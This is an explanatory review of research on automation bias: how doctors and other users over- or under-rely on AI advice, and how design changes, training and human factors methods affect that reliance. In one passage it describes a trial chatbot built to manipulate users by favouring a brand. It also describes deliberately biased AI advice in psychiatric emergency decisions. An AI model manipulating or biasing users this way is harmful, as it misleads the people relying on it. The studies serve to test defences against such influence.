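People trained to use AI can still follow its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

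Doctors with error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The loss was probably larger on the three cases with flawed recommendations, because the average also includes three cases with no inserted errors. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician.

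The trial had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have prevented some errors. In Skitka's second experiment, students taught specifically about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors, and no form of training reduced omissions. In 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* then tested a nudge in a trial of 72 doctors trained in using AI.

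The 14-point loss also comes from comparing good advice with bad, so it does not mean that doctors would do better without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial of 60 doctors who had trained in AI. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without.

### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people chose to bet on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human.

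The opposite tendency is called algorithm appreciation. In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people numerical advice and varied only its supposed source. People generally moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. But professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

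The two sets of findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, whereas Logg's mostly judged advice without learning how accurate it was. Romeo and Conti also note that failures, particularly the first, can seriously damage trust. This suggests that the same software could provoke aversion in a control room where operators see every false alarm, and appreciation in a clinic where doctors rarely learn whether the AI was right.

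Doctors can have access to a capable AI model and still gain little from it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on complex diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from the model. They may have dismissed its correct suggestions or asked it the wrong questions.

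In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group listed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their list. Their final lists included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. The advice helped, but these doctors still did worse than GPT-5 alone, which scored 77.1%.

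In 178 cases the doctor's first list was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Doctors corrected their answer in 85 of these cases and kept a wrong one in the other 93. The study cites other work in which doctors described filtering an AI's output through their existing reasoning. This habit is sensible if the AI is unreliable, but it screens out the most useful advice, which is advice the doctor's own reasoning did not produce.

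The kidney doctors and the mammogram readers erred mostly in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the kidney doctors formed a view before seeing any advice. Another is that neighbouring ratings on a mammography scale are easier to confuse than two kidney diseases, so a wrong rating looks more plausible than a wrong diagnosis. The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

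### Measuring the two errors separately

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers usually measure both by recording a person's first answer, showing them the AI's advice and then recording their final answer. Four of the possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer are the most informative.

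| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate rejection |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

The under-reliance rate is how often a person's final answer is still wrong after a wrong first answer and correct advice. In the kidney trial, it was 52% (93 of 178 cases). The over-reliance rate is how often the final answer is wrong after a correct first answer and wrong advice. If the first answer and the advice agree, it is hard to tell from the final answer which one the person relied on.

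The over-reliance rate should be calculated only from correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 correct first answers (about 1.5%) became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But 69 appears to be the total number of correct first answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone. The true rate was therefore probably higher than 1.5%, though nothing in the trial suggests that it was large.

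The catch rate covers all of the AI's errors, while the over-reliance rate excludes those the reviewer would have made alone. A reviewer who catches few errors but rarely over-relies on the AI needs more skill or better information. If the AI errs often and the reviewer often over-relies on it, changing how the advice is presented is more likely to help.

Asking for a first answer can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In the kidney trial, the AI group's first lists were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors who worked without AI. The doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew that help was coming. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the benefit of the advice better than comparing the AI group's first and final lists.

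When advice is visible throughout a task, researchers can use a separate unaided group to estimate how often people would have made the AI's mistake anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did this with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. The AI assistant also ran during the unaided consultations, but the doctors could not see its suggestions. Showing the suggestions raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%, although one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

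When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of the aided doctors' leading diagnoses matched its mistake, but so did 38.8% of the unaided doctors' diagnoses. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to over-reliance on the advice, and the study was too small to rule out chance.

Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these measurements, because they record a person's attitude to the system as a whole, whereas appropriate reliance depends on telling good advice from bad in each case. Skitka's students would have appeared suitably sceptical on a questionnaire about the aid's reliability. People may also trust a system because it agrees with them, or follow one they distrust because they have no practical alternative. An intervention that raises trust may lead people to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

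Measures of reliance also have gaps. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. To measure reliance this way, researchers need to know the right answer to every case, which is easy in a test set but often impossible at work. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often don't show when a tool is useful to a clinician. For example, a doctor might reject a tool's diagnosis but order a valuable test because of it.

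### When deferring is reasonable

Someone who always defers to a machine will have the worst possible over-reliance rate and may still be making a good decision. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A doctor is right with probability *a* and the AI with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is:

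*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 95% of the time, they will disagree in 230 of every 1,000 cases on average. The AI will be right in 190 of those (83%) and the doctor in 40, so a doctor who knows nothing else about these cases should defer. Always deferring gives 950 correct answers instead of the 800 the doctor would reach alone, even though it turns 40 correct first answers into errors.

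To do better, the doctor has to know which advice to doubt. Rejecting half of the 40 wrong suggestions gains 20 correct answers, but rejecting just 10% of the 190 right ones loses 19. The over-reliance rate falls from 100% to 50%, but the doctor gets only one more answer right. With these accuracies, rejecting advice helps only if the doctor rejects wrong suggestions at more than 4.75 times the rate for right ones.

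This defence does not apply to Skitka's students, who knew that their gauges and map were right. Nor does it apply to a radiologist who is looking at a possible small bleed and knows that the software often misses them. In both examples, people have information about the particular case that should outweigh the machine's general record.

If a reviewer has no such information, deferring may be rational, but the reviewer then adds nothing to the AI's accuracy. An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, as reported by Medical Economics, goes further and argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors and AI together. This claim is broadly in line with the pooled results from Vaccaro and colleagues.

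A reviewer can also be justified in overruling an AI that is probably right, if wrongly accepting its advice would do much more harm than wrongly rejecting it. If the two disagree and there is a 17% chance that the AI has missed a cancer, a further test is usually sensible, but the same chance that it has wrongly recommended a harmless follow-up scan is a much weaker reason to cancel the scan. A reviewer may therefore be right to accept the AI's warnings much more readily than its reassurances. An evaluation that counts every rejected suggestion equally would make this look inconsistent.

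## Which design changes make people rely on AI more appropriately?

A design change improves reliance only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. The main options differ in how they might do this, what they require and how they tend to fail.

| Design change | Intended effect | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | People think before they accept advice | Time and effort on every case | People reject more good advice too |
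| Explanations | People can check the reasons for an output | Reading time | A plausible explanation makes a wrong output more convincing |
| Confidence cues | People know which outputs to doubt | Producing a reliable score | A high score reassures people about a wrong output |
| Alerts | People stop before a risky action | Interruptions | People get used to dismissing them |
| Defaults | The safer option takes the least effort | Little, once in place | People accept the default in cases where it is wrong |
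| Training | People learn how the AI fails and how to check it | Staff time | People know about the problem but act as before |

### Cognitive forcing

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

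The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Forcing raised the share of these that people answered correctly from 8% to 27%, but people working without the AI got 49% of them right. Accuracy across all the questions barely changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right, from about 72% to 67%.

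This trade-off gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. If forcing always raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by five when the AI was right, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by nearly four points. A hospital might accept that loss if missed bleeds do far more harm than false alarms.

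Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chooses an interface based on a satisfaction survey could easily pick the wrong one.

Forcing may also have helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 77% to 57% in the higher-scoring half and from 50% to 37% in the other half, though the second change could have been due to chance. Both rates fell by about a quarter, so this is weak evidence that forcing helped one group more. The difference was clearer on the full task, which included choosing the replacement, because only the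 higher-scoring half reliably improved when the AI was wrong.

Later experiments suggest that a prompt's effect depends largely on what people have to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before giving feedback on the draft, one group identified assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts and the "what if" group the most, but neither differed reliably from the group with no prompt. The assumptions prompt was therefore better than the "what if" prompt, but perhaps no better than having no prompt.

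An adjusted analysis by Ghosh and colleagues shows lower accuracy with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. But it also shows higher accuracy on flawed drafts than on sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions prompt.

Forcing has also failed in a task closer to safety-critical work. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants used advice from a biased AI to make decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Three forms of forcing failed to reduce the effect of the AI's bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Answering first did not help in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment either.

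One possible reason is that forcing makes people spend longer on a question without giving them anything new to help them answer it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises existing forcing designs because they still explain only the machine's decision. It proposes "hypothesis-driven" support, which would help people test the answers they are considering. A radiologist who suspected a small bleed could look at the evidence for and against it, whatever the software had concluded.

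Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals in high-stakes fields may accept the extra effort, whereas consumers typically abandon systems that demand it. A hospital cannot rely on this acceptance if staff see no benefit from the delay.

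### Explanations

An explanation can expose an AI's mistake or make it more convincing. People may take an explanation as a sign of competence without checking whether the reasons are good. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the likely benefit. If so, an explanation should help only when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and, in most of the studies, was right 80% of the time.

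Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The highlighting made no reliable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who could see the route followed fewer wrong suggestions, presumably because checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze.

Written directions, such as "left, up, right", described the same route but took much more effort to check. People who received them followed wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. When the line instead changed colour where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

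People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. They were willing to give up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use. Both findings support the view that people choose how much to check, and that designers can influence this choice by making checking easier.

The maze explanations revealed the error whenever the AI was wrong, which many real explanations do not. An overlay on a head scan can help a radiologist dismiss a false alarm, but it cannot help with a missed bleed, because the AI has flagged nothing for it to highlight. This fits the pattern in Taib and colleagues' mammography study.

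Designers have also combined explanations with forcing by leaving out part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. In these tasks, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations, which made the AI's advice easier to check, reduced it more.

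Before running a full experiment, designers can do a simpler test of an explanation by timing how long reviewers take to confirm or refute an output with and without it. If the times are about the same, the explanation is unlikely to help reviewers catch more errors and may only make the output look more authoritative.

### Confidence cues and wording

A confidence cue shows people how likely an output is to be right. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' conditions, people saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, but this made no reliable difference. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models often sound confident by default and cannot reliably express uncertainty, so designers may have to get a confidence score from another source.

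Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested behavioural nudges on 72 doctors in a trial they posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Doctors in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score with a coloured traffic light. The score was the average of ratings from three other language models.

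Doctors given these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). That average includes the cases with sound recommendations. If the cues made no difference in those cases, the gain in the cases with flawed recommendations would have been about 15 points.

The intervention, which the researchers call a behavioural nudge, changed how the recommendation looked and also gave doctors the combined opinion of three more AI models, which the control group did not have. A plain sentence reporting the other models' low confidence in the answer might have worked as well as a red light. To separate the effect of presentation from that of information, researchers could give every group the same score and vary only whether it appears as plain text or as a traffic light. The benchmark figure would need its own comparison.

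If the benefit came from the added information, it depends on the other models being right when ChatGPT is wrong. Researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. ChatGPT's natural mistakes could be a harder test, because models that learned from similar data may make the same mistake and give it a green light.

Suppose reviewers catch half of an AI's errors when its outputs carry no confidence cue. When a light marks each output red for low confidence or green for high confidence, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because the green light reassures them. If 70% of the errors are marked red, the overall catch rate rises to 62%. If only 40% are, it falls to 44%. Trials of confidence cues should therefore separately report the catch rate for errors marked as high confidence.

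The wording of an AI's advice can change how much people rely on it, even when the underlying information stays the same. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Some received advice from a deliberately biased AI that was much more likely to suggest sending the police if the man in crisis was African-American or Muslim.

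People without AI advice showed no bias against African-American or Muslim men when deciding whether to call the police. When a biased AI recommended calling the police, both clinicians and non-experts became more likely to call them for these men. When the same output appeared as a flag for risk of violence, their decisions showed no detectable bias.

The flags also weakened the influence of an unbiased AI. Clinicians' odds of calling the police rose by a factor of 2.7 when it recommended doing so, but by only 1.6 when it used flags. Non-experts did not reliably respond to its flags. Softer wording may therefore protect people from a poor AI, but it may also lead them to disregard some good advice.

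### Alerts and defaults

Hospitals have long used software that warns prescribers about allergies and drug interactions. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts concern risks that clinicians already know about or that do not matter for the patient, so a high override rate does not prove carelessness. But each needless alert gives clinicians more practice in dismissing alerts, which leads to habituation, a weakening response to a repeated prompt or warning. Approval prompts for AI agents carry the same risk.

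An interruptive alert stops people until they respond, while a passive one appears on the screen and lets them carry on, but is easier to miss. Interruptive alerts can change behaviour a great deal, and can do more damage when they are wrong. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a US trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Prescribers dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% under usual practice. The trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

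The timing and appearance of warnings also matter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe brain-imaging research in which people often disregarded warnings that interrupted another task, because the two competed for attention. People disregarded the same warnings much less when they appeared at a quieter moment. Other research cited in the paper found that varying a warning's appearance slows habituation. These findings come from computer security, where a warning can often wait a few seconds, unlike a collision alert.

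In a trial, Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by favouring a brand. People who saw no warnings followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other two.

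The trial had about 30 people in each group, so it cannot establish which warning is better, but it gives designers no reason to assume that a more demanding warning is safer. It is also a reason to measure what people do as well as what they notice, because four-fifths of the participants never flagged a manipulative message and the successful warnings did not increase their reported awareness of manipulation.

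Defaults can have large effects without interrupting anyone. Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported in 2016 that generic prescribing at the University of Pennsylvania's health system rose from 75% to 98% after it made generic drugs the default, with a checkbox for opting out. The default worked well because a generic drug suits nearly every patient. Defaults are less suitable for accepting an AI's output, because the right response varies from case to case. They are better suited to steps that are nearly always worthwhile, which in radiology might include opening the original images before the AI's overlay, or requesting a second reading when the radiologist and the software disagree.

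### Training

Teaching people that automation bias exists does not reliably prevent it. Among the students Skitka studied, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and flawed recommendations still misled doctors who had been trained in AI.

Research on misinformation shows a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which participants learned to spot emotional manipulation, but got no better at telling true content from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In the chatbot trial, explaining the manipulative tactics beforehand did not reliably help people resist them.

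Letting people experience an AI's failures may work better than warning them about those failures. In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues taught 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered some of the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Test cases planted in routine work can provide similar experience.

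Training also needs to be specific. Radiologists know where to look if they have been taught that the software often misses small bleeds, but not if they have only been told that AI makes mistakes. This knowledge goes out of date when a software update changes which errors the AI makes, so staff then need new training or at least a notice of what has changed.

Universities have begun to teach these skills before students treat patients. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture with a chatbot exercise. It notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

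### How reliable is the evidence?

Research on nudges has a history of exaggerated effects. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for publication bias, the tendency to publish striking results and leave others unpublished, the estimate fell to 0.04, with an interval that reached zero.

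Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of this problem by collecting all the trials from two large US nudge units, teams that apply behavioural science to public services. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The nudges raised the rate of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in published academic trials. DellaVigna and Linos attributed much of the gap to publication bias, which small academic samples made worse.

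The same arithmetic applies to the trial of 72 doctors. Its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so only a difference of more than about 6.3 points would be statistically significant in a trial of this size. If the true benefit were three points, about 15% of such trials would show a significant benefit, and their estimates would all be more than twice the true figure. The 7.6-point result may still be right, but a hospital should expect a smaller gain until a larger trial confirms it.

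Defenders of nudges reply that interventions as different as a default in prescribing software and a reminder letter work in different ways, so some may have large effects even if the average is near zero. They also point out that a gain of 1.4 points can be good value when a nudge costs almost nothing and reaches millions of people. Both replies are reasonable, but in a safety-critical system, a small average improvement would not turn a reviewer who misses most errors into a dependable safeguard.

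Research on AI advice also has some protection against publication bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues registered four of their five studies in advance, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues registered theirs. The trial of 72 doctors is also registered, and FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* reproduces the registration, which lists a single site in Lahore and an expected enrolment of 50. Vejandla and colleagues' paper shows that journals sometimes publish studies of failed interventions.

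Most of the experiments on forcing and explanations used online workers with little at stake. Buçinca and colleagues, who paid participants $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, expect their findings to apply more widely because experts also use mental shortcuts. Consistent with this, Adam and colleagues found that biased recommendations swayed both clinicians and non-experts. But experts have more knowledge to draw on when a prompt makes them think again, so forcing could help them more. In the maze studies, larger bonuses made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, so experiments with low pay may overestimate how often professionals would follow them.

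The sessions were also short. Ghosh and colleagues' sessions took about an hour, which was long for this research. None of these experiments can show how someone responds to a prompt they have seen a thousand times. Habituation could eliminate the benefit, or regular prompts could make checking a low-effort routine. An organisation that adopts one of these designs should measure the catch rate and the false override rate at the start and after several months of ordinary use.

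### When is it acceptable to steer professionals?

Every interface steers people to some extent, because something has to appear first and some option has to be the easiest to choose. Some designs, known as dark patterns, exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards choices that may conflict with their interests. Professionals have particular reason to object to hidden steering because they are answerable for the decisions it influences.

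Organisations should disclose the nudges they use to change how people rely on AI. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudges, argued that nobody should use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public. Disclosure need not remove a nudge's effect. In a 2015 experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, defaults still influenced people's choices about end-of-life care after the researchers had told them about the defaults. A hospital can tell radiologists that it mixes test cases into their work without revealing which ones they are.

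Professionals also need a practical way to disagree. They should be able to override the AI in an individual case without a penalty or a burdensome form. They should also be able to challenge the design, for example by reporting that a traffic light turns green too readily, and someone with the authority to change it should have to respond.

Designs that steer professionals should help them do their task. For example, a prompt to look again at a likely site helps a radiologist find bleeds. Preselecting "accept" to clear the queue faster serves the employer, while the radiologist remains responsible for whatever they miss. Many designs serve both the radiologist and the employer, since fewer missed bleeds also mean fewer lawsuits. One way to tell whose interests come first is to ask whether the hospital would keep the design if it made readings more accurate but slower.

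## How does behavioural evidence become a design requirement?

Radiologists may read a scan less carefully when the software has not flagged it. This finding is useful, but engineers can't build or test a design against it. They need a requirement with a number in it and a test that the design could fail. Human factors specialists turn the finding into both through a series of steps, each using the output of the one before. The table shows these steps for the head-scan software.

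| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and interview | Shifts in the reading room, accounts of difficult cases | A description of how radiologists find bleeds and handle flags |
| List assumptions | That description, the design documents | Statements about people that could turn out to be false |
| Look for unsafe interactions | The assumptions, a diagram of who controls what | Ways a patient could come to harm, with causes |
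| Estimate error probabilities | The unsafe interactions, the working conditions | A rough ranking of what to fix first |
| Write requirements | The ranking, the harm the hospital will tolerate | Limits that a test can check |
| Build a prototype | The requirements | Something radiologists can use |
| Simulate with real users | The prototype, scans with known errors | Measured catch rates, false override rates and delays |
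| Monitor after release | Logs, overrides, incident reports | Corrected assumptions and reasons to redesign |

The order is looser in practice, because a simulation often sends designers back to their list of assumptions.

### Observing the work

Developers usually know much more about how well their software reads images than about the rooms where people will use it. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from the UK's professional body for human factors (CIEHF), describes what Google Health found when clinics in Thailand adopted its software for detecting diabetic eye disease. The software had read stored images as well as specialists did. But lighting varied between clinics, and the software rejected many photographs for poor quality, including some that human readers could interpret. Staff retook photographs several times, patients waited longer, and some got referrals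 they did not need. When the internet connection slowed, queues built up.

Watching staff work in a few clinics before release might have turned these problems into requirements. For example, the software would have to accept photographs taken in a clinic's ordinary light and keep working on a slow connection. Making it more accurate on good photographs would not have solved either problem.

Observers can see what people do, but not what they notice or why they decide as they do. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation techniques for finding this out. One of these is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s in studies of fire commanders. An expert recounts a difficult case from memory. The interviewer builds a timeline and then goes back over each decision, asking what the expert saw, what else they considered and what a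 novice would have missed.

A radiologist might describe how a referral note mentioning a fall and blood thinners led them to find a small bleed on a scan the software hadn't flagged. If several colleagues describe similar cases, the designer has learned that the note helps people catch what the software misses and should appear beside the images. A designer who had only timed the radiologists might have removed the note to save space.

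Hierarchical task analysis is more mechanical. The analyst breaks a goal such as "report the scan" into smaller goals, and *Hierarchical Task Analysis* recommends looking for the main sources of error in each and changing the design where this will help most. The people who do the job should check the result. In *Estimating the impact of label design*, Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024) studied how nurses give intravenous drugs. A researcher and a pharmacist with 15 years' experience drafted the list of tasks, and experienced nurses then found tasks missing from the draft.

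Experts also forget things, tidy up their stories and use skills they can't put into words, so what they say in interviews is best treated as hypotheses to test in the simulator.

### From assumptions to unsafe interactions

Every design makes assumptions about people, and many of them are never written down. For the head-scan software, one might be that the radiologist opens every flagged scan within five minutes. The hospital can check this by comparing the time of each flag with the time someone opened the scan, separately for day and night shifts. Another might be that radiologists who disagree with the software will overrule it. A third of the radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey felt legally vulnerable when they did so, so this assumption should be tested early. Boeing's expectations about how pilots would respond to MCAS were also assumptions that needed testing.

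System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps analysts find assumptions that nobody thought to list. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient dying of an untreated bleed. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the process and what information each controller gets back. Here, the software sets the order of the queue, the radiologist decides what the report says, and the emergency doctor decides on treatment.

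For each control action, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe and work out what might cause each one. The table shows this analysis for one action, in which the software moves a flagged scan to the front of the queue.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | The images never reach the software, so a scan with a bleed looks like one the software has cleared | Mark every scan that the software has not analysed |
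| It happens and causes harm | A false flag puts a healthy patient's scan ahead of a stroke patient's | Limit how far a flag can push back other urgent scans |
| It happens too early or too late | The flag arrives after the radiologist has given the all-clear | Alert the radiologist when a late flag contradicts a finished report |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The radiologist opens the scan, takes a phone call and closes it, and the scan loses its priority | Keep the priority until someone files a report |

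In the last row, nothing has broken. The radiologist opened the scan within five minutes, so the hospital's data would support the original assumption even though the patient was still waiting. The assumption should have been about reporting the scan rather than opening it.

STPA gives no probabilities, so analysts cannot tell from a long list of unsafe interactions which ones matter most. They can also miss hazards involving anything they leave out of the diagram. Gaube and colleagues note that hospitals may send out-of-hours scans to outside companies, which may use different AI systems. A diagram of the daytime reading room would not include those companies or their systems.

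### Estimating error probabilities with HEART

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will make a particular error. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing from an oil and gas industry group, gives two principles that the analysis methods share: any task can fail even in the best achievable conditions, and worse conditions make failure more likely.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, turns those principles into a short calculation. J. C. Williams introduced it in 1985 while working for Britain's state electricity generator. An analyst matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a nominal error probability for good conditions. The analyst then picks from 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum effect, and judges what proportion of that effect applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

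error probability = nominal probability × the product of [(effect − 1) × proportion + 1] over all the conditions

A proportion of 0 makes a condition's factor 1, which changes nothing, and a proportion of 1 applies the full effect.

Suppose the error is clearing an unflagged scan that contains a bleed, and the analyst starts from a nominal probability of 0.003. The radiologist is short of time to detect and correct errors (maximum effect 11, proportion 0.4), and small bleeds give a weak signal (maximum effect 10, proportion 0.3). The calculation is:

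0.003 × [(11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1] × [(10 − 1) × 0.3 + 1] = 0.003 × 5 × 3.7 ≈ 0.056

On this estimate, the radiologist would miss about one such bleed in 18.

The three published values are right, but the nominal probability is for a different kind of task. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the original tables, where 0.003 applies to putting a system into a new or original state by following procedures, with some checking. Reconnecting a pump after maintenance would be an example. Reading a head scan seems more like a "complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill", which has a nominal probability of 0.16. The next table shows how much this choice matters when the two conditions stay the same.

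| Type of task | Nominal probability | Estimate with both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Very familiar, with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.007 |
| Follows procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| Routine, rapid, fairly low skill | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Complex, high skill | 0.16 | 2.96 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so analysts cap the last result at 1. The method's closest description of searching an image therefore implies that a hurried radiologist would miss every small bleed the software missed, which is not believable.

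Even if 0.003 were the right starting point, its published range of 0.0008 to 0.007 would put the final estimate between 0.015 and 0.13. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), written for Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the upper limit of the published range as 0.009, so analysts should check which version of the tables they are using.

### How far to trust the numbers

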